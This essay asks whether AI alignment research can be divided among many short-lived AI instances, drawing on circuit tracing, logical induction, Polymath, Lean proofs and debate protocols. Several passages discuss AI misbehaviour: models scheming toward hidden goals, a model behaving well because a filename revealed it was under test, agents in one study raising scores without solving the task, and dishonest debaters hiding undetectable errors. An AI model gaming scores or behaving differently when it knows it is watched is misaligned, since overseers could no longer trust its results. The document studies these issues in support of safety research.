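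Extra context could make an investigator worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator summaries of 50 Petri conversations, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which other investigators almost never raised. The summaries helped with one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, which investigators found in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But investigators found the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts, down from 60.

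Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so the summaries drew attention to the wrong subject. In the April study, by contrast, agents made better progress when they could read all the team's findings, which were about the problem they were working on. A team of auditors might do best if some members read the shared findings and others started without them.

### Is the difficulty in the model or in the tools?

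Interpretability seems hard to split, partly because each finding changes what to look for next. In the investigation of the poem, for example, the experiments at the line break made sense only after someone had read the first graph. Better tools could remove some of the difficulty.

An examination of a model can be hard to split because the model's parts can affect an answer by several routes at once. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, some features led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while others led directly from Dallas to Austin. An instance that studied only one of these routes could report a real mechanism and still explain only part of the answer.

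Other mechanisms divide quite neatly. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of features to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to work out that it ends in 5, which together gave 95. This is close to what Simon called a nearly decomposable system, and two instances could study the two parts separately with little communication. But a planner would not have known to divide the work this way, because people who learn addition at school do it differently. The planner could split the work only after tracing had revealed the two parts, and that tracing was the most important part of the work.

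Immature tools add to the difficulty. Circuit tracing takes the original model's attention patterns as given, without explaining them. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small", a crucial step changed what the model attended to, so the graph could not show it. Researchers also had to group features by hand, and they found the raw graphs of little use until they built an interactive program for exploring them. An agent that gets only a long list of features faces a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter such lists several times before their investigator could use them.

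Better tools can turn a matter of judgement into a list of separate tests. If the right hypothesis is the g-th one a researcher tries, and each test takes h hours, the search takes g × h hours. A graph reduces g by pointing to likely mechanisms, and automation reduces h. If the guesses can all be written down in advance, separate instances can test them at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues point out that some details, such as the token or layer where a computation happens, can be found by trying every possibility. An instance that suspected planning somewhere in a couplet could have asked others to test every position, and their results would have shown that the line break mattered. Lindsey and colleagues expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often remain the hardest part, especially in more capable models.

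A third obstacle is that nobody has a good score for explanations. Anthropic calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging". Sheshadri and colleagues knew which behaviour each model had, so they could try many versions of a tool on 12 of the models and keep the versions that revealed it. Lindsey and colleagues had no known answers to check against, so they had to decide for themselves whether a graph gave them satisfying insight.

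One possible score is how well an explanation predicts the results of new interventions. Agents could then propose and refine many explanations in parallel, as they did with training methods in August. But in circuit tracing, the way the method carries out an intervention guarantees that some effects will match the graph, so an agent could earn points for predictions that could not fail. Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in what the model writes, which are not guaranteed to match. A score based on those changes would be harder to exploit, especially if someone other than the agent chose the interventions.

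Even with such a score, the investigation of the poem would have needed at least three rounds, one after another: the graph for "rabbit", the experiments at the line break, and the graph for "like". Adding instances can't reduce that number, but better tools can shorten each round. If a round took ten minutes instead of two hours, all three would take half an hour instead of six hours. One instance could then do them all in one short session, with every earlier result still in its context.

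## Can conceptual and mathematical alignment work be divided?

The researchers who traced the rhyme could run another experiment whenever they doubted their explanation. Some alignment research can't be tested this way. Nobody can yet observe how a far more capable system would respond to a training method, and no experiment can refute a definition of "agency". Mathematical work often doesn't need experiments, but other people can check a proof line by line.

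### Easy to check, easy to divide

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is measured by a number that goes up or down, like the scores in Anthropic's August study. In the second kind, which he calls normal science, people check ideas with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. People can evaluate the third kind, conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing about it.

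Carlsmith, a philosopher, classifies research by how people check it, not by how bold its ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. His examples of conceptual alignment research include attempts to define agency formally, overall strategies for building AI safely, and the first papers on iterated amplification, the plan behind Ought's workspaces.

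Carlsmith expects alignment work to be easier to automate if people can check it by experiment or proof. If developers can tell good research from bad, they can train a model on that judgement, or at least keep adjusting the system until its work improves. If they can't, the model may learn to write whatever appeals to its evaluators. Physicists and mathematicians have often reached agreement through experiment or proof, whereas philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about very old questions. Carlsmith does think the best models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates when he wrote. He suggests automating the experimental research first, then using it to test ways of supervising the rest.

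Work that is easy to check may still be hard to divide. A computer might take seconds to verify a proof whose central idea took one person years to find. Conversely, ten instances can each write an objection to a safety plan without consulting one another, even if nobody can tell which objections are right.

### The case against dividing everything

Sceptics of factored cognition point to ordinary companies. Suppose a business owner knows what she wants from a contract but not the law, and her lawyer knows the law but not her business. The sceptics would expect an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than these two could write together. The owner without legal training doesn't know which of her plans raise legal questions, and the lawyer doesn't know which questions to ask. This problem persists even though people have had centuries, and plenty of financial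 motive, to solve it.

Engineering work can also be hard to divide. A team building an instrument might assign one person to the laser, another to the electronics and a third to the software. The best solution to a problem with the laser may be to change the algorithm, or to accept a less precise laser because customers never needed the precision. Somebody has to understand several parts at once to see this. Ten engineers can manage by constantly explaining things to each other, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each probably can't.

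The sceptics accept that production lines work, but argue that a plan to align AI *entirely* by dividing problems succeeds only if every important subproblem divides well. If the plan has 50 such subproblems, and each independently has a 95% chance of dividing well, the chance that they all do is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

This is a serious objection to a rule that no instance may ever work for long or see much of a project, but a much weaker one to using short-lived instances where they suit the work. If a laboratory can't divide one of 50 subproblems, it could give that one to a person or a long-running instance and divide the other 49. It would have to supervise a long-running instance in some other way, so it would lose some of the safety benefit of short sessions.

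A large tree of workers could also select for the wrong answers. A worker near the bottom might ignore her question and instead write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a gripping but false argument. Her supervisor might find it convincing and pass it upward. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because given enough workers, some will write such messages by accident, and supervisors will pass the most persuasive ones furthest up the tree.

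Ought's tree with three levels of delegation has a million workers at the bottom. If one in 10,000 of them writes a message like this, there are 100 such messages. Two workers must forward each one before it reaches the top, so if each forwards it with probability r, the expected number that arrive is

100 × r²

One message arrives if r = 0.1, and 25 arrive if r = 0.5. A message that is five times as likely to get past each worker is 25 times as likely to reach the top, or more than 15,000 times as likely in a tree with six forwarding steps. True messages are more likely to get through only if the workers can recognise that they are true. Workers often can if they are able to run an experiment or check a proof, which is one reason the sceptics are less pessimistic about those cases. In conceptual research, workers may have to judge an argument only by how convincing it sounds.

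### Would copies of one model work together better?

One reply is that many failures of human organisations come from conflicting interests. Employees exaggerate their own contributions, and departments compete for budgets. When economists explain why large firms exist and why bargaining wastes so much effort, they mostly assume that people want different things. Copies of one model that all work towards the project's success might avoid these problems. They would also cost less than human staff, so a project could use far more coordinators than a company can.

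But people who want the same thing can still need a lot of time to learn what the others know. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the residents of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. They then replaced most of the rules with a tax. Residents could do anything, but had to pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This saved a great deal of time, even though the residents already trusted each other to be honest. Each resident could see from the price how much an activity would harm the others, and nobody else had to find out how much that resident wanted to do it.

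AI instances would face the same difficulty, even if they shared the same goals. An instance building a lie detector may know that two more days of work would make the detector much more accurate, but only the orchestrator knows which experiments are waiting for it.

Another reply is that developers could put as much effort into a single protocol for briefs, notes and reports as a company puts into training all its employees to work together, and every copy could then use it. For 1,000 employees with one week of training each, that effort is about 20 years of working time. Ought's relay players had no such protocol, and some of them might have done much better with one. The sceptics largely accept this, but add that if so much depends on the protocol, somebody should be testing it. The instructions that helped SearchSwarm's main agent delegate are a modest example of such a protocol, but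 explaining how to write a brief is easier than explaining where to split a problem that nobody understands yet.

One of the sceptics still expected that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone. He pictured the copies working closely in small groups, posting to shared forums, offering rewards for solutions, and refusing to join a hierarchy of strangers with 15 minutes each. The nine agents in Anthropic's April study had broad tasks and a shared forum, which makes their setup more like the one he pictured than like Ought's tree.

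### Theory that takes one person years

Even a perfectly cooperative team can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that much of the theory behind alignment consists of such steps. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum thread about ways around this problem, quotes his description of work that requires a researcher to "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years". His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry.

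In a toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. A team of 184 could finish in 25 years, and a team of 10,000 would be no faster. The numbers are invented, and researchers disagree about how serial the real work is. Readers in another forum thread, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as holding that safety research is harder to do in parallel. They also cite an interview in which Christiano appears to reject this view.

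AI could shorten the serial pieces without dividing them. A model that thinks ten times as fast as a person might finish a 25-year piece in two and a half years, if it could retain its understanding of the problem for that long. Short-lived instances would have to pass on the developing theory intact thousands of times, including in its early stages, when it may be little more than a feeling that the usual concepts are wrong.

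Fresh instances might have an advantage here because they have no years of work to defend, so they might question a framework that their predecessors had settled into. Scientific fields sometimes advance only when a new generation learns the old framework without becoming attached to it. But instances of one model all have the same training, so even a thousand of them may not bring the fresh perspective that a new generation of scientists does.

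Soares also argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He sees each strong newcomer start a new line of research, which does little to speed up the existing ones.

This could mean that the work is indivisible because each line of research depends on a way of thinking that one person can't easily pass to another. It could also mean that the field has no agreed framework. Researchers who disagree about what the problem is will not split it between them, even if it would divide easily once they agreed. The observation may also partly reflect selection, because someone who joins an existing project and does it well is less likely to stand out as a strong newcomer.

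One way to tell these explanations apart would be to add capable researchers to a single line of work whose members already agree on the question, then see whether the work speeds up. AI makes this test easier because developers can tell an instance which line to follow. So far, unlike Soares's newcomers, copies of one model have converged on the same few methods in both Anthropic studies unless something pushed them toward different ones. In the August study, even that effect wore off.

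The lack of a framework seems the better explanation for why people don't stack, since researchers in fields with settled methods routinely join one another's projects. But somebody still has to produce the framework, and this may be the serial work Soares has in mind.

### A solution whose parts do not match the problem's

The history of logical induction shows how division can help with such work. The problem was how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved. The ten-billionth digit of π either is or isn't a 7, but someone who hasn't computed it should probably put the chance at 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't explain how to do this, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Carlsmith lists a 2016 paper on this problem by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI among his examples of conceptual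 research.

Nobody knew at first what a complete solution would look like, but the researchers could name properties it should have. The probabilities should eventually converge, and those of a claim and its negation should eventually add up to one. A reasoner should also notice patterns, such as 7s making up about a tenth of the digits, long before it can prove anything about a particular digit.

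Garrabrant looked for systems that had one or two of these properties, then for systems that had more of them. In April 2016, MIRI announced two papers that each addressed half of the problem. One showed how to learn logical relationships between claims before being able to prove them, and the other how to learn statistical patterns when the answers arrive after long delays. Each method worked by itself, but nobody knew how to combine them.

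The full solution, published that September, did not join them. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Traders follow strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. Let Wₙ be a trader's net worth on day n, which depends on how the undecided claims turn out. The trader exploits the market if, for some fixed amount b,

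Wₙ ≥ −b on every day, however those claims turn out,

while the most it could be worth grows without limit. A logical inductor is a way of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

Every property on the list follows from this requirement. Suppose the price of a claim kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 and back. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents per swing without risking more than a small fixed amount. Because no trader can do this forever, the price has to settle. Now suppose a claim kept trading at 50 cents while its negation traded at 40. Buying both costs 90 cents, and exactly one of them will pay a dollar, for a profit of 10 cents. Because no trader can keep making that profit, the sum of the two prices has to approach one dollar.

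The algorithm combines all the possible traders, gives them limited budgets, and each day chooses prices at which the combination can make almost no profit. It doesn't have separate components for making prices settle and making them add up. If an orchestrator had asked a different instance to write a module for each property, it might have received several good modules and still been no closer to assembling them into a logical inductor.

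The separate work was still useful because it showed that each property could be achieved and provided a list of tests for any new idea. Short-lived instances could do much of this work. One could try to build a system with a single property, and others could each check whether a proposed system has a particular property and look for a counterexample. But one researcher, or a small group working together on the whole problem, still had to notice that a single requirement about traders might cover every property on the list.

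Even this example is only partly conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Mathematicians can check the proof that the algorithm satisfies the requirement, but researchers have to rely on argument to judge whether resisting traders is the right standard for good reasoning and whether it helps with alignment.

### Mathematics by many hands

The sceptics of division are much more optimistic about mathematics. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers tested something close to factored cognition when he invited anyone to help solve a difficult problem in the comments on his blog. He hoped many people could each contribute small ideas without anyone having to think very hard. In this first Polymath project, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments in 37 days and found a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem.

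The contributions were short, but all the contributors could read the whole discussion and change direction together. Gowers had proposed a particular approach at the start, but the proof they found used a different one. Like the forums in Anthropic's studies, the project combined small contributions with shared context, with nobody assigning subtasks from above.

A later Polymath project had a clearer division of labour. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. His proof runs through three stages:

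1. An estimate shows how evenly prime numbers are spread among certain sequences.
2. That estimate determines a number k. For any suitable pattern of k whole numbers, infinitely many shifted copies of the pattern contain at least two primes.
3. The narrowest suitable pattern gives the maximum gap between those primes.

Zhang needed a k of 3.5 million. The Polymath group, led by Terence Tao, improved all three stages at once. People who were good at computer searches could look for narrower patterns without understanding the estimate in the first stage, because they needed only the current value of k from the others, which is an unusually short handoff. Within months the group had reduced k to 632 and the gap to 4,680.

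Zhang had supplied the plan, working largely alone. That November, James Maynard, who was not part of the project, announced a different method for the second stage that reduced the gap to 600. The group adopted his method and reached 246. The group greatly improved both proofs, but both major changes of method came from outside it. Two cases don't establish a rule, and Tao had independently found an idea similar to Maynard's. Still, the cases fit the pattern in the research by AI agents, where parallel work was most productive once someone had defined what counted as progress.

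### Lemmas that fit before anyone proves them

AI systems now divide proofs more finely than the Polymath group did. They use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that starts with a theorem stated in Lean and an ordinary written proof. If the theorem is too hard to prove directly, an agent proposes a set of smaller claims, or lemmas. Before anyone works on lemmas L₁ to Lₘ, the agent must prove that together they imply the theorem T:

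(L₁ and L₂ and … and Lₘ) ⟹ T

Lean checks this proof. Only then can the system send independent lemmas to different agents, who may divide them again in the same way.

Few other kinds of research have such a guarantee. In Yan's imaginary example, the mismatch between the subagents' bird and background emerged only after both had finished. In Lean, the pieces are certain to fit before the agents start. An agent can prove L₃ without knowing what T is, and no agent needs to trust another's report, because Lean checks each proof. Lean rejects a false proof however persuasive it is, so the sceptics' worry about selection doesn't apply to this part of the work.

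Lean's check shows that the lemmas would be enough to prove the theorem, but not that they are true or any easier to prove. Lean will accept a plan in which one lemma is false, because the implication can still hold, and the agent assigned to that lemma will then search for a proof that doesn't exist. Lean will also accept a lemma that merely restates the theorem.

*LEAP* (2026) describes a system that allows for such failures. It drafts its own plan and keeps the lemmas in a graph that can hold several alternative plans for each goal. Only one plan has to succeed, but it needs all of its lemmas. If a plan has ten lemmas and agents have an independent 90% chance of proving each, it succeeds about 35% of the time. With three such plans that share no lemmas and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72%. The single blocked subproblem that sceptics describe therefore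 ends one plan, but the project can continue if someone can think of another.

Written proofs also leave out steps, so a system that follows one may have to work out some of the mathematics itself. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) proves each result from the statements of its lemmas before proving the lemmas. It formalised the main theorems of seven research papers, five of them from a leading conference on theoretical computer science, and found a gap in one of the published proofs. It could assume clearly labelled results from earlier papers, and all but two of the conference results needed such assumptions.

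### Who supplied the plan for the spheres

The best-documented example from 2026 is a proof about packing spheres. In three dimensions, the densest arrangement is the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. In eight dimensions, mathematicians already knew of a very dense arrangement, the E₈ packing, which fills π⁴/384, or about 25%, of the space. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement is denser.

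Her proof builds on a result from 2003 by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. They showed that any function f that meets certain conditions gives an upper limit on the density Δ in d dimensions:

Δ ≤ f(0)/f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½)

Here f̂ is the function's Fourier transform, which describes it as a mix of waves. The conditions include that f is never positive at a distance of 1 or more from the centre and that f̂ is never negative. To settle the question in eight dimensions, someone had to find a function whose limit exactly equals the density of the best known packing. Cohn and Elkies had reduced a problem about infinitely many arrangements to a search for one function with a short list of properties, but it still took 13 years before Viazovska found it.

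Other people could then divide the work of verifying Viazovska's proof. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska began translating it into Lean in March 2024, according to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026). They and their collaborators wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan of definitions and lemmas linked to Lean code. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* describes how they posted many small subtasks online for volunteers to reserve. Viazovska's function combines two simpler ones, a and b. The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b. One volunteer could prove this while another proved the inequalities that the combined function has to satisfy, as long as both used the same definitions.

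The definitions took some foresight. They involve integrals along paths in the complex plane, and in ordinary mathematics the exact path makes no difference. But Lean's library contained a key theorem only for rectangles, so the team defined its paths with horizontal and vertical lines. Parnas wanted planners to settle this kind of decision before anyone starts on the parts.

In February 2026, Gauss, an AI system made by the start-up Math, Inc., finished the proof in five days. The Lean code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. Hariharan and colleagues report that Gauss worked directly from their blueprint and code. *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, published by her university, EPFL, likewise describes it as helping to complete intermediate steps. Scientific American quotes a co-founder who was surprised that the system suddenly produced the entire formal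 proof, which might suggest that Gauss started from nothing.

Gauss then formalised the related proof for 24 dimensions in about 120,000 lines. Math, Inc. says that this time Gauss received only the published paper. People no longer had to write the blueprint, so the AI did at least some of the work of dividing the proof into lemmas, though the mathematical idea still came from the paper.

The finished code for eight dimensions was correct but hard to use. Gauss repeated the same arguments in different places, wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long, and proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. A person would normally have turned a repeated argument into a lemma that others could use. Workers who see only their own lemma would likely duplicate work in this way, though Hariharan and colleagues don't say how Gauss divided the job internally. Shortening the code to 60,000 lines was harder than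 generating it. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the team had started the project mainly to understand her proof better and build a library for later work.

Alignment researchers who want to use these methods would first need a theorem to prove. Suppose a team wants to show that a certain training method cannot produce a model that deceives its users. It would have to define in Lean what counts as deception, what the model can observe and what the training does. Agents could then divide the proof into hundreds of lemmas, and Lean could check every one, but Lean can't check whether the team's definition of deception covers a misleading half-truth. *Beyond the Library* handles a milder version of this problem by having agents translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original paper. Human experts also review the result. The alignment team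 would have no original paper to compare its definition with.

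## Who puts the pieces together, and can the result be trusted?

Lean lets an agent prove that a set of lemmas implies a theorem before anyone works on the lemmas. Most research has no such check. Suppose 1,000 instances each study a small question about whether a new model lies, and one reports a lying rate of 2% while another reports 30%. Someone has to find out why they disagree, set the next day's tasks, and eventually say whether the model is honest enough to release.

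The orchestrator needs the context that the individual instances lacked. To reconcile two reports, it has to know how both instances worked. To set new tasks, it has to know which ideas have already failed and why. It also has to know what nobody tested, which no report can include if each instance knew only its own task. The orchestrator could be a person, a long-running AI, or another tree of short-lived instances.

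### A thousand reports a day

If a person needs ten minutes to read a report, reading 1,000 reports a day takes about 167 hours. That would occupy 21 people for eight hours, and each would know only about 48 of the reports. By Brooks's count, the 21 readers form 210 pairs, and in any pair, one person might have read a report that contradicts one the other read.

A single reader could take a random sample instead. In eight hours she can read 48 of the 1,000 reports. If 50 reports contain the same mistake, she has a 92% chance of seeing it. If only five contain it, her chance is 22%. Sampling is even worse at finding conflicts between reports. If exactly two reports contradict each other, the chance that she reads both is about 1 in 440. She would get a fair estimate of how often the instances make common mistakes, but she could easily miss a single result that should change the project.

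Summaries would let her cover all the reports. If instances condense each batch of 25 into one page that takes ten minutes to read, she can read all 40 pages in under seven hours. But each instance has to guess what matters from only 25 reports. Two contradictory reports have a 2.4% chance of landing in the same batch. If they land in different batches, she can notice the conflict only if both summaries keep the relevant detail. If each has a 50% chance of keeping it, both will keep it 25% of the time. OpenAI's book summaries lost clues in a similar way.

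She could combine these methods by reading the summaries, the reports that instances flag as unusual, and a random sample of the rest to test the flagging. This is probably the best use of her day, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that when an agent picks out the key results, the reader has to trust its choice. A large volume of work also puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly, so they catch fewer mistakes.

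### A long-running AI or another tree

An AI orchestrator reads much faster than a person, but 1,000 reports of 500 words each come to about 670,000 tokens, more than five times the context of the main agent in SearchSwarm. Even an AI with room for all 1,000 reports would need notes or summaries by the end of the first day. If two summaries seemed to conflict, though, it could reopen the original reports within seconds.

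This instance would know the project's purpose, see all the results and write all the briefs. Developers who divided the work because they did not trust the model would have to trust this copy of it or watch it closely, which is at least easier than watching 1,000 instances. A long context also has its own problems. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not change their plans when the results gave them reason to, and an orchestrator that did the same would misdirect the other instances' work.

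In a tree, each instance might combine ten reports or summaries. Combining 1,000 reports would then take three rounds and 111 instances, with 100 at the bottom, ten above them and one at the top. Some results combine well this way. Counts of lies can be added up, and the ten worst conversations overall must appear in the lists of the ten worst from each branch. A tree works less well when nobody knows in advance how the results should be combined. A report in one branch may undermine a report in another, and the instance at the top can notice only if the relevant details of both are kept through two rounds of summary. That instance sees only what a person reading the summaries would see, and it lacks her knowledge of the project.

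*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a small, informal experiment in which a team of agents formed a false shared picture of its situation, although each agent behaved reasonably in its own role. A single agent in the same scenario did not form a false picture. The author speculates that one agent should have the job of "keeping the state" and directing the others. This is only one commentator's test, but it suggests that somebody has to be responsible for the overall picture.

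### Who assembles the safety assessment?

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents and human researchers study whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. The plan produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

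Early in this process, people set the research directions and assemble the assessment from experiments agents have run. Later, agents propose the directions and the measures of success, and increasingly write the assessment. People then act more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. The assessments may come to rely on concepts people don't know.

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, experts reliably agree on what counts as success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, as when most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether.

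Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the physicists. Alignment researchers may not get a similar chance, because they may discover that an assessment was wrong only by deploying a misaligned model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that a task may be fuzzy partly because it lacks safe feedback from outcomes.

Many judgement calls are hidden in tasks that look clear-cut. For example, an instance might have to run 100 scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour and count the failures. The seemingly objective count depends on somebody's decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and what counts as a failure in an ambiguous conversation.

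An agent might also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In one of the paper's examples, it saves a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The model then behaves well, and the agent correctly reports no failures. A reviewer who reads only the result has no reason to check the filename.

Some mistakes could become harder to find as agents improve, even if no agent sabotages the work. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice, and a highly capable agent may use arguments that people cannot follow. Once agents also design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure affects all the research that uses it as a target. In a milder version of this problem, agents in the April study raised their scores without solving the task.

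### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every report in it is sound, because the reports may share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the persona selection model, the view that AI assistants are something like characters in a story the language model writes.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Say the assessors start with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, ten of them make the odds 1,024 to 1 against scheming, a probability of about 0.1%. Now let there be a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce the same good results as a safe one. After n papers, the probability of scheming is

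P = (0.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ) / (1.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ)

For ten papers this is about 9%, more than 90 times the independent estimate. Another thousand papers with the same assumption would leave it at about 9%. Testing the assumption would be far more useful, but an instance that sees only one paper can't know that the other nine depend on it.

Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal every connection either. Three results could be linked so that either none or exactly two are wrong. If all four ways this can happen are equally likely, you learn nothing about either of the others alone by checking one result, but checking two lets you work out whether the third is wrong. The connections can also change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learns to influence its own training, all the papers that ruled this out may become wrong at once.

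### The proposed remedies

People could map the connections they know about in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which and attaches a probability to each link. An assessor using the diagram would not count the ten papers as ten independent results, but it would omit any connection that nobody had noticed.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest "compactification", in which an agent would periodically write a small number of new papers that capture the findings of the whole body of research, rather than choosing a few existing ones. A second agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new ones, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. This would give human reviewers much less to read. It is still only a proposal, and even a perfect score would not show that the original conclusions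 were right, because the new papers could reproduce a mistake that all the originals share.

Developers could instead try to train agents to be better at fuzzy tasks. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent may learn to predict the wrong thing. To find out whether the training worked, someone would have to judge the new tests, which people were already bad at.

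Another option is to divide the fuzzy task into parts that people can judge more easily. One part might be deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. That still takes judgement, so dividing the task helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole. Somebody also has to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't deal adequately with connected uncertainties.

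They propose testing such methods on finished research projects too recent to be in the agents' training data. People who aren't experts in the subject would work on these projects with agents, using different team structures and review processes. Because the right answers are known, the tests could show which kind of orchestrator puts the pieces together correctly.

### A mistake that nobody can find

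Dividing an argument into steps doesn't always make its mistakes easier to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which two people defended different answers to a physics question, breaking their arguments into smaller claims until a human judge could decide one directly. Even after the researchers had improved the rules several times, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

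A mathematical example shows how this is possible. RSA-2048 is a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it *is* prime can choose some number X and make two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that at least one claim is false. The honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and nobody knows how to find them. Dividing the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every small range contains no factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could see that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

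To build such an argument, a debater supports the answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and keeps repeating this step. After enough steps, the argument is likely to contain some false claims that make the wrong answer easy to support, but even the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

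If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees 20 correct steps, as in an honest argument. Honest arguments can be just as long. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half of either was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to reach the right answer.

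This can affect a divided research project even if nobody is dishonest. A thousand instances could each check one step of a safety assessment, and the assessment could still fail because of a mistake that none of them can recognise. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws. They think many important decisions have no such argument, and that the problem limits iterated amplification as well as debate.

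Writing out the whole argument would avoid the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version that a person could check may be far too long to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Betting on where the mistake is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of debate. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without finding her mistake. Alice chooses one of his estimates and bets that it is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until a human judge can answer the remaining question directly.

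Code review works in a similar way. A reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a long program but can still say which parts look unreliable and ask for tests. The program passes only if its programmer can show that those doubts are unreasonable.

This makes it much less profitable for Alice to hide a mistake that she can't find herself. If one of her ten subclaims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one she picks is probably true, so his estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same trick at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point, and she earns almost nothing by betting on it.

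The main theorem has two parts. Suppose the debate goes down d levels, and ρ measures how sensitive each conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a sufficiently stable argument, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. If she uses any other strategy, some Bob can hold her average earnings to at most

c / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

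where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can make smaller with more computation. In training, Alice therefore does best by answering correctly almost all the time.

Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The errors don't have to be independent. If three subclaims are all true and the conclusion needs any two of them, it takes errors on at least two to overturn it. The expected number of errors is at most 3ε, so the conclusion is overturned with probability at most 1.5ε, and ρ is 1.5. If the conclusion needs all three, one error is enough and ρ is 3.

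The difference grows with every level. Seven levels with three subclaims each lead to 2,187 questions at the bottom. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gives a useful signal. That is about 17 debates when ρ is 1.5, but 2,187 when ρ is 3, so in the second case debate has no advantage over checking every question. Most proofs fall in the second case because every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence.

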